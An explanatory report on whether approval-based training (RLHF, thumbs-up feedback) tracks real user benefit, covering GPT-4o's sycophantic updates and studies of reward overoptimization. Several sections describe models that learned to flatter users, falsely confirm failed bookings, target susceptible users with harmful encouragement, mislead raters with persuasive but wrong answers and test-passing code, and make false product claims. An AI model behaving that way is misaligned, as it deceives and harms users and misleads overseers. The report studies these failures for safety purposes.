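OpenAI replaced HH by restoring a late March version, known internally as GG, as the default. GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said publicly that the last couple of updates, including GG, were too sycophantic. But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those improvements. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating model, GPT-5, until August.

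Some users then demanded GPT-4o back, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. The company planned to retire it for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI withdrew the most absurd version within days, but a milder one stayed in general use for over four months.

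The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that conversations could go badly wrong, but not how often the model was the cause, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. The same caution applies to praise. To Vima describes a man in Arizona who says that GPT-4o talked him out of suicide and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. He may be right, but like the Cambridge-Somerville men, he can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Only comparing similar users of different versions could have shown whether GG did more harm than good, but at the time OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress, and its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

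One of the first warnings came in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails praising ChatGPT. The senders said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. By a satisfaction score, the senders would have ranked among the company's happiest customers.

By comparison, McCord published her findings of harm 33 years after the Cambridge-Somerville program ended. Developers can find and reverse some mistakes far faster than that. But HH was an easy case, because its behaviour changed abruptly and anyone could recognise the problem from a single screenshot. A screenshot wouldn't show that a student is learning a little less each month because an assistant does the homework, or that someone is gradually ceasing to call friends. If every version of the assistant has the same effect, comparing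 two versions won't reveal it either. The longer a harm takes to appear, the more other things will have happened in the person's life that could explain it.

### Satisfaction over a longer period

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as sycophancy, even if A/B tests looked good. That August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed its use of feedback and was improving its measures of long-term, real-world usefulness.

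Waiting to collect feedback should help with answers that please people at first but annoy them a week later, such as a confident but wrong repair guide. But later feedback still measures only satisfaction. The Cambridge-Somerville men had three decades to think about the program, and most of those who gave an opinion still said it had helped.

OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People return to useful tools, but also to products they struggle to stop using. Return visits may not reflect satisfaction very closely either. Among the Google developers, the correlation between the mood of a developer's early messages and whether they used the assistant again a few weeks later was only 0.15.

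A company can also end up optimising for return visits without training its model on them. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that if a company tests many small changes and releases only those that keep users coming back, the testing works like natural selection. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to care about how often users return. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

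### Following an A/B test for longer

A developer could find out whether a version benefits people by keeping the random assignment of an A/B test and changing what it measures. It would choose an outcome in advance, such as exam results, loneliness or money lost to bad decisions. It would then leave each group on its version for several months and compare the groups on that outcome. Cabot's study had the same design, but with far fewer people and a much longer follow-up.

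By the same rule of thumb, only about 6,400 people in each group would be needed to detect a very small difference in well-being, a twentieth of a standard deviation. Getting them to report back is harder. If lonely users of one version are less likely to answer the final survey, self-selection distorts the result just as it distorts thumbs-up ratings. A developer could pay people to respond, or ask permission to use records kept by others, such as a school's exam results. Users would also have to agree to the study.

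Time is another obstacle. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so it might replace both versions before a six-month test ended. Testing a lasting feature, such as how readily the assistant reassures people, would be more useful because the result would still apply to the next model. In the meantime, the company could count early signs of trouble in both groups, using the kind of classifier that produced the 0.07 percent estimate.

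The closest example is a study in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They found that ChatGPT's more humanlike voice mode made no difference to people's emotional well-being. MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that both the model's and the user's behaviour can influence social and emotional outcomes. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes, which shows that heavy use is a poor sign of benefit. It doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT, and those who were already lonely may have used it more.

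The researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion stalled for months. OpenAI added the reminders in August 2025, after reports that some users had been badly affected. If the study was too small, OpenAI had enough users to repeat it with a hundred times as many people.

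## What does training on approval do to the link between approval and benefit?

Even a much larger study would describe only the versions of ChatGPT that it tested. Training changes an assistant's answers, so a developer who finds that approval tracks benefit in today's model can't assume the same of a model trained to win approval. The social programs provide no evidence on this question, so the evidence has to come from mathematics and from experiments that train a model on approval and then measure something other than approval.

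### How a good proxy can fail

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated motorway with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so data on ordinary driving did not show that average speed could rise without journeys getting shorter.

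Approval could fail in the same way. It may match benefit closely across the answers an assistant gives now, and poorly across answers that are rare until training makes them common. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage this can do, using the following quantities:

- *r* is the correlation between approval and benefit across the starting model's answers.
- The approval gain is how far training raises average approval, in standard deviations of the starting model's approval scores. The benefit gain is the same thing for benefit.
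- *D*, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. For each answer, divide the trained model's probability of giving it by the starting model's probability, and subtract 1. *D* is the average of this over the trained model's answers.

An unchanged model has a *D* of 0. A model that gives only the best-liked half of its old answers gives each of them twice as often, so its *D* is 1. If it gives only the best-liked hundredth, *D* is 99. The limit is

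benefit gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (approval gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*))

To prove the formula, let *a* be approval and *b* be benefit, both measured in standard deviations from the starting model's averages. Let *a* = *r* × *b* + *e*, where *e* is the part of approval that benefit doesn't account for. The approval gain from training then equals *r* times the benefit gain, plus the rise in the average of *e*. Across the starting model's answers, *e* has a variance of 1 − *r*², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a model with divergence *D* can raise the average of *e* by at most √((1 − *r*²) × *D*). Subtracting this maximum from the approval gain and dividing by *r* gives the formula.

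Suppose approval scores follow a bell curve, and the trained model gives only the best-liked half, tenth or hundredth of the starting model's answers. The table compares the benefit gain the formula guarantees with the expected gain if approval and benefit vary together in the simplest bell-curve pattern.

| Answers kept | Approval gain | *r* = 0.9, guaranteed | *r* = 0.9, expected | *r* = 0.2, guaranteed | *r* = 0.2, expected |
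|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-liked half | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.91 | 0.16 |
| Best-liked tenth | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 | −5.9 | 0.35 |
| Best-liked hundredth | 2.67 | −1.9 | 2.40 | −35 | 0.53 |

A negative guarantee means that the formula rules out only losses larger than that. With the strong correlation, some benefit is certain until the model keeps fewer than about 4 percent of its old answers. With the weak one, nothing is certain even at the mildest step. (Dividing by *r* may seem to favour weak proxies, but it doesn't. When *D* is 1, the best guarantee any training could achieve is 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.10 for one of 0.2.)

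Developers can keep *D* small by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, using a large reward model to represent the true goal and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without a penalty cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. The score rose slightly when they added a penalty, to 16.81 with the best setting of the usual penalty and to 16.94 with a penalty based on *D*.

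### When people badly overrate a few answers

The expected gains in the table keep growing even when the correlation is weak, while the guarantees fall ever further. The outcome depends largely on the kind of mistake people make. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent error, and ask what happens as selection becomes stricter. ("Goodhart's law" is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

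If the errors follow a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that the top-scoring options are still mostly good, and the link between approval and benefit weakens extremely slowly. If large errors are somewhat more common and the possible benefit has a ceiling, benefit rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. The dangerous case is a "heavy tail", in which enormous errors are more common than enormously good options. The highest scores then belong mostly to options that people have badly overrated, and within that group a higher score goes with a worse result.

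People might slightly overrate or underrate nearly all of an assistant's answers, while one answer in 10,000 tells a lonely user that they have a unique gift and wins more approval than any honest answer could. A developer who sampled 100 answers would probably not see one like this. Training that searches millions of answers for the highest scores would find such answers and make them common.

How strongly one can safely select depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99 it can be counterproductive to keep less than the top 14 percent of options, and that safely keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. By their rule for bell-curve errors, a correlation of 0.99 should be enough for selection up to about one option in 50 billion. A developer who knows the correlation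 but not the shape of the errors therefore knows very little about how much training is safe.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the usual penalty in RLHF doesn't remove this problem. If errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows ever greater benefit. If they are heavy-tailed, some models can score arbitrarily high yet be no more useful than the starting model. The reward models examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but the paper warns that future sources of reward may not.

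A thumbs-up counts the same however pleased the user is, so no single answer can earn an enormous score. But a single answer can do enormous harm, as when somebody stops taking a necessary medicine. If that answer earns an ordinary thumbs-up, approval is wrong by a huge amount as a proxy for benefit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the size of a proxy's errors depends on how bad the true result is, there is no limit to the harm that optimising the proxy can cause.

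### The rise and fall of the true score

The best-known measurement of this pattern is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than they could practically collect from people, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its judgements and optimised language models to score well on the proxies. At first both scores rose, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

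For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gain = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, another measure of distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. A little calculus shows that the gain peaks at one value of *d* and is gone by the time *d* is about 2.7 times as large. Beyond that, the model is worse than before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model. In those tests, GPT-4 did the judging, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

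Developers would benefit from knowing how much further they can safely train if they collect more feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

But these experiments measured how far a reward model departs from the judgements it imitates. A reward model that predicted every user's thumbs-up perfectly would have no such gap, and training on it could still harm people if the users were wrong. The experiments are therefore good evidence that optimising hard for an imperfect score can backfire, but they did not test how well human approval tracks benefit. Stronger optimisation also had mixed or negligible effects on sycophancy and disempowerment in the tests of Anthropic's own reward models.

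### Harm aimed at a few susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

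The users wanted support for a harmful habit, advice on whether to try something harmful, answers to political questions, or help with a booking. In the booking task, the assistant's tool failed, but users could not see this. They tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In the other settings, it learned to encourage harmful choices and agree with extreme opinions. It learned these behaviors within a few rounds of training.

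In this first version, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, so it is not very surprising that the model learned it. Williams and colleagues then ran a more informative version of the conversations about harmful habits, in which most users rewarded sound advice and only a few susceptible users rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from background information and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

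A high overall correlation doesn't protect such users. Suppose approval matches benefit perfectly for 98 percent of users and is exactly reversed for the other 2 percent. The overall correlation is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, which would look excellent in any test. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can raise approval in both by helping the first and harming the second. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average over all users, so it can hold while the 2 percent get steadily worse advice.

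The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations but left the assistant more likely to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, and adding safety examples improved models' scores on these tests without making them much safer. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

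Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it. It can learn what pleases raters in general but not what works on a particular rater. An assistant that remembers its users has much more information it could use to target each of them.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its authors designed the feedback. They chose situations where they expected trouble, and they call the feedback in one of those situations unrealistic. The results show that if some users reward harmful answers, a model can learn to identify those users during training, but not how many real people give such feedback. Some of Claude's users may do so, since people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave thumbs-ups.

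### Raters who got worse at spotting mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people rate the output of language models from before and after training, without knowing which was which. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had a reliable answer key, so the researchers could compare what people approved of with what was correct. They hired 35 people with reading experience to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could also run the programs on their own tests.

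For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in training, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to do the same for programming. They had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the answer key.

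| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

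Correctness hardly improved in any of the three models. The trained reading models invented or selected evidence more persuasively and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests even when it was wrong. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the answer key instead, correctness rose and people accepted wrong answers far less often.

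In the programming task, human approval had a 0.49 correlation with correctness. Under the first table's assumptions, this correlation is too low to guarantee any benefit, even if the model drops only the less-liked half of its answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for some time among the strongest evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, looked at the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The program had cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer, and the reward models never saw the stories. Training under these conditions couldn't teach the model to be right and could only make its arguments sound more convincing.

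Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward went up. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it didn't fall as it had in their rerun of the original set-up.

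The replication covered only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human raters. Several things changed at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward model seeing the story and how much from the answering model seeing it. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming task, but they found that roughly a third of its problem descriptions were also missing their endings, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as part of the design, since real raters also work with limited time and information.

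That defence has some merit. The customer-service annotators, who read transcripts without seeing the company's records, had much the same problem as the reward model without the story. But it changes what the experiment shows. Wen and colleagues' result is evidence about training on judges who can't see whether an answer is right. In the corrected version, where the relevant facts were available, a reward learned from people's preferences raised a measured result by 23 points, which is evidence for the opposite claim in a different situation. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users, and the replication's authors still think that optimising for feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, though they object to this particular evidence for it.

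### Asking people after the consequences

If approval fails because people give it too early, a developer could wait before asking for it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping advice in *RLHS*. A customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks an assistant about three products. The assistant can see the products' listed features, while the customer sees at most their prices. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

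The researchers trained small Llama models in two ways. In one, a larger model playing the customer compared conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the larger model first learned what the customer had bought and whether the product met the requirement. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer's ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the benefit score fell to −0.71. With hindsight, the ratings reached only 0.41, but the benefit score was 0.18.

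They then tried two of the trained models on 200 real people, who role-played the shopping task.

| Model trained on | Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | Rating after learning what they had bought | Benefit score | Regret rate (returned the product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The participants liked the two assistants equally well at first, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings therefore would not have shown which assistant was better. For the model trained on immediate feedback, ratings given straight after the chat also had no detectable relation to how well people had done.

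The simulated consequences don't need to be very accurate. The simulator predicts what happens after a purchase without access to the assistant's sales pitch, so a more enthusiastic description of the television can't improve the predicted outcome. When the researchers used the small assistant model itself as the simulator, the benefit score was still positive (0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator).

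Delaying a rating helps only if the consequences appear before the user gives it. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from stopping early shrinks by a constant factor with each added step of hindsight. If each day matters 99 percent as much as the day before, a week of hindsight reduces that maximum by only about 7 percent, while a year reduces it by about 97 percent. Shopping is an easy case because a customer can check a product's resolution on the box. Simulating whether someone will be happier after leaving a partner would be much harder.

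A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the claims made by the models trained on immediate feedback. It varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming it was there rose from 11.8 percent before training to 67.9 percent afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The probabilities the model assigned to these facts changed much less than its claims did, so training had mostly changed what it reported rather than the information it could have given the customer.

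After training, the assistant also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning the risk, and these statements became almost twice as harmful to customers. They became 57.8 percent more frequent in the shopping task, but only 7.9 percent more frequent across a wide range of other assistant roles and 4.1 percent more frequent on political questions. These results come from the models trained for *RLHS*, so they help explain the shopping experiment but don't independently confirm it.

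### From small models to deployed assistants

The people relying on the answers did not supply the training feedback in any of these experiments. Williams and colleagues and the *RLHS* team used simulated users, and Wen and colleagues used reward models or simple tests. Real people took part mainly as judges of the finished models. Their judgments show that people can like a harmful assistant as much as a helpful one, but not that training on their own approval would have produced the harmful one. Simulated users may be more consistent than real ones, and so easier to exploit. Some real users would have checked the television's specifications, and many would have stopped trusting an assistant after their first bad purchase.

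The models were also small and are now old. Williams and colleagues found the same kind of harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still far weaker than the assistants people use today. Greater ability could make the harm worse or reduce it. A stronger model can learn more about its users and find subtler ways to please them, as Williams and colleagues expect. It can also solve more problems, which gives it an honest way to earn approval that a weaker model doesn't have. The replication by Chandna and colleagues gives some support to the second possibility, since the newer model's accuracy did not fall even with the shortened stories, but one experiment on reading questions isn't conclusive.

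Companies combine approval with other training signals, though the GPT-4o update shows that this isn't always enough to keep approval linked to benefit. Cursor's results suggest that training on users' reactions can go well.

These effect sizes therefore shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The rise in false claims from 12 to 68 percent occurred in one small model, in a shop where being honest often meant losing a good rating. The conditions that produced the harm are more likely to apply to other models, because they don't depend much on model size. Approval training went wrong when the judge couldn't see the fact that mattered, as with the failed booking, the missing story and the hidden resolution, or when some users wanted an answer that was bad for them. It went well when the facts were available and the model could answer correctly.

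This evidence suggests that training on approval would keep improving an assistant's spreadsheet formulas but make it worse at admitting that a booking has failed, unless the developer waits before asking users for ratings or checks whether the booking went through. Waiting would help less with advice about a partner, and a model with a long memory of its user could learn which answer that person hopes to hear.

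A developer also has to keep checking the link between approval and benefit as training goes on. In Wen and colleagues' study, programming students misjudged about 31 percent of the original model's programs and about 46 percent of the trained model's, though the students were no less skilled or careful. A developer who had measured their accuracy only once, on the original model, would have trusted their later judgments too much.

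## How large a gap is large enough to matter?

A developer who keeps measuring the link between approval and benefit also has to decide how weak a link is acceptable. People who disagree about the warning may have different standards in mind, because a gap between approval and benefit can matter in at least three ways:

1. Training on approval makes users worse off in total than they were with the starting model.
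2. Training on approval leaves users worse off than they would have been if the developer had used a better signal that was available.
3. Training on approval seriously harms a minority of users whom the developer could identify.

It takes a much larger gap to cause total harm than to cause either of the others.

### Harm in total

Suppose that for each request a model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one that users approve of most. Real training is more gradual, but this version is easy to calculate. Measure approval and benefit in standard deviations from the average of the model's answers to that request, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. If they vary together in the simplest bell-curve pattern, an answer that is one standard deviation better liked than average is *ρ* standard deviations more beneficial, on average. So

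expected gain in benefit = *ρ* × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve typically lies above the average. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. With a correlation of 0.5, keeping the best-liked of 16 answers therefore raises benefit by about 0.88 standard deviations.

Now suppose that the correlation is positive (*ρ*₁) on most tasks and negative (*ρ*₂) on a share *q* of them. Suppose also that the stakes are *s* times higher on those risky tasks, so that one standard deviation of benefit is worth *s* times as much there. The average gain per task is

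*m*(*n*) × [(1 − *q*) × *ρ*₁ − *q* × *s* × |*ρ*₂|]

which is negative when

*q* > *ρ*₁ / (*ρ*₁ + *s* × |*ρ*₂|)

The table gives this break-even share for some illustrative inputs.

| Correlation on most tasks | Correlation on risky tasks | Equal stakes | Stakes 20 times higher | Stakes 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 83% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 62.5% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
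| 0.2 | −0.3 | 40% | 3.2% | 0.7% |

The stakes make the most difference. If every task mattered equally, training on approval would do net harm only if approval were misleading on at least 40 percent of tasks, even in the last row. But risky tasks could plausibly matter 100 times as much as ordinary ones. If a good answer about a spreadsheet saves five minutes more than an average one, the equivalent difference on a risky task would be about eight hours, and a bad decision about a marriage or a medicine can easily do more harm than losing eight hours.

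The negative correlation matters just as much, but there is less evidence for it. The 0.5 is close to what Wen and colleagues found when programming students judged code. The −0.3 is close to the figure for mathematics tutoring, but that study compared different people, not different answers to the same request. If the true correlation on risky tasks is zero, as the job-training results would suggest, the total cannot be negative, whatever share of tasks is risky.

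The number of answers, *n*, doesn't affect the break-even share. Choosing from more answers moves the total further from zero without changing its sign. This holds only while the correlations stay the same, and stronger training can weaken them.

Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 paper. If the correlation were −0.3 for all of these messages and 0.5 for the rest, training on approval would do net harm once the stakes were about 86 times higher in these messages than in the others. If the correlation were −0.3 for only a quarter of them, roughly how often Anthropic found sycophancy in Claude's relationship conversations, the stakes would have to be about 350 times higher. Net harm is possible, but it requires fairly extreme assumptions. Even then, users would be worse off than with the starting model, but might still be better off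 than with no assistant.

### Harm compared with a better signal

Suppose user approval has a correlation with benefit of 0.5 on ordinary tasks and −0.3 on risky ones, and the stakes are 20 times higher on risky tasks. If 2 percent of an assistant's tasks are risky, that is well below the break-even share of 7.7 percent. Choosing the best-liked of 16 answers then gains an average of 0.65 units of benefit per task, where a unit is one standard deviation of benefit on an ordinary task.

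If the developer ignored approval on the risky tasks and chose answers at random, the gain would rise to 0.87 units, because choosing by approval tends to select the worse answer on those tasks. If expert ratings had a weak correlation of 0.2 with benefit on those tasks, using them instead would raise the gain to 1.01 units, more than 50% above the gain from approval alone. An assistant can therefore be good for its users overall while its developer wastes a large part of the benefit it could have provided.

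There is no minimum share of tasks that must be risky before this kind of loss matters. A better signal is worth using whenever its extra benefit exceeds its cost, and whether it does depends on the stakes. If every task had the same stakes, the expert ratings would raise the total gain by only about 2 percent, and the developer might reasonably decide not to use them.

A better signal is often scarcer, too. Suppose that on ordinary tasks, an expert's judgement has a correlation of 0.9 with benefit and approval has a correlation of 0.5. If the expert has time to compare four answers, the gain is 0.93 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.88 gained by using approval to choose among 16. If the expert can compare only two, the gain is 0.51, and approval is the better choice.

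Businesses have had similar trouble with easy measures. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared several rules a company could use to decide whom to target when the goal was revenue over 18 months. A rule based on predicted long-term revenue detectably beat the company's existing practice, but rules that aimed for revenue in the first one to six months did not.

### Serious harm to a few people

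Now suppose only one task in 1,000 is risky. With the same correlations, the stakes would have to be nearly 1,700 times higher before the total turned negative. But if those tasks came from one user in 1,000, an assistant with 100 million users would have 100,000 such users. If an update made one in 100 of them stop taking a medicine they needed, it would seriously harm 1,000 people.

The relevant number here is

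people harmed = users × share at risk × increase in each person's risk

and no amount of time saved on spreadsheets appears in it. Someone who thinks that many small conveniences can outweigh a few grave injuries will want to add everything up, as in the break-even calculation. Someone who doesn't will set a limit on the number of people harmed, however large the other benefits. This is an ethical disagreement, and better measurements of correlation won't settle it. It is easier to agree when the developer can identify the people at risk, since it can then protect them without making the assistant worse for everyone else.

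Even a perfect randomized experiment may not reveal how many people an update harmed. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines a treatment's harm rate as the share of people who would have done better without it. Suppose 10 users in 1,000 have a crisis with the old version of an assistant and 12 in 1,000 with the new one. The experiment can't show whether the new version caused two crises and prevented none, or caused 12 and prevented 10 in entirely different people.

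Approval might not fall even among the people harmed. The same paper describes a treatment that worsens nobody's score on the easy measure but still harms some people through a separate effect, even though a higher score harms nobody. Similarly, an AI update could please every user at least as much as before and still give a few of them the wrong dose.

### When a correlation across answers isn't enough

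The calculations so far apply to a developer choosing among one model's answers. But developers also choose between versions of a model, and a correlation measured on the old version's answers doesn't guarantee that a better-liked version will be more beneficial.

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a drug prolongs life, so they use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease, so drugs that suppress the irregular beats looked promising. Journal Watch reported that in a trial of three such drugs, 63 of 755 patients on either of two of them died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other failures, such as fluoride,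 which made bones denser, but the number of fractures went up.

The same thing could happen with an assistant. In a hypothetical test, a developer tries an old version and a more reassuring new one on 1,000 requests each, counting correct answers as beneficial and wrong ones as not beneficial.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 650 |
| Correct answers that users approve of | 560 (80%) | 585 (90%) |
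| Wrong answers that users approve of | 120 (40%) | 210 (60%) |
| All answers that users approve of | 680 | 795 |
| Correlation between approval and correctness | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Within each version, users are clearly more likely to approve of correct answers, and the correlation across all 2,000 answers is also positive (0.36). Yet from the old version to the new one, approval rises from 68 to 79.5 percent while correctness falls from 70 to 65 percent. A developer would usually get better answers from the old version by selecting those users approve of, but would pick the less accurate version by comparing approval rates.

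This is a case of the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate causes better outcomes on average. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the risk. These questions apply quite directly to AI.

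- Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? A more flattering assistant may win approval and also make people too sure of themselves.
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Easy questions tend to get answers that are both popular and correct. Making the tone warmer raises approval without making any question easier.
- Could the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? An update might mostly please people who want reassurance, while approval tracks benefit mostly among people who want working code.

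### Testing a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, break it into four conditions. The treatment must affect the surrogate, it must affect the true outcome, and the surrogate must help predict that outcome. The fourth condition is demanding because the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome any better.

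For an assistant, this means that a thumbs-up must be equally strong evidence of a good result whichever version received it. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, because 82 percent of the old version's approved answers are correct but only 74 percent of the new version's are. The condition also failed in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where people liked the two assistants about equally right after the chat but only one left them better off.

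*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that researchers can't prove that a treatment has no remaining effect at all. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore suggest estimating two separate quantities:

- the adjusted association, which measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome go together among people who received the same treatment;
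- the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate.

A trial of a drug for an eye disease shows how differently the adjusted association and the relative effect can turn out. The researchers asked whether patients' eyesight after six months could stand in for their eyesight after a year, measured with the same test. The adjusted association was 0.75, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.82. The relative effect was 1.45, but its interval ran from −0.48 to 3.39. The trial therefore showed that patients who saw well at six months usually saw well at a year, but not whether a drug that improved eyesight at six months would also improve it at a year.

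This is because every patient adds evidence about the association across patients, but the whole trial compares only one drug with a placebo. Similarly, ten million rated conversations with two versions of an assistant can measure the association across answers almost exactly, but they provide only one comparison between versions.

Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for have drawn the same conclusion. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe three levels of evidence for surrogates, from weakest to strongest: biological plausibility, a correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients, and randomized trials showing that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. According to technical guidance for NICE, the British agency, a correlation across patients is not enough. Its German counterpart regards a surrogate as highly reliable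 only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85.

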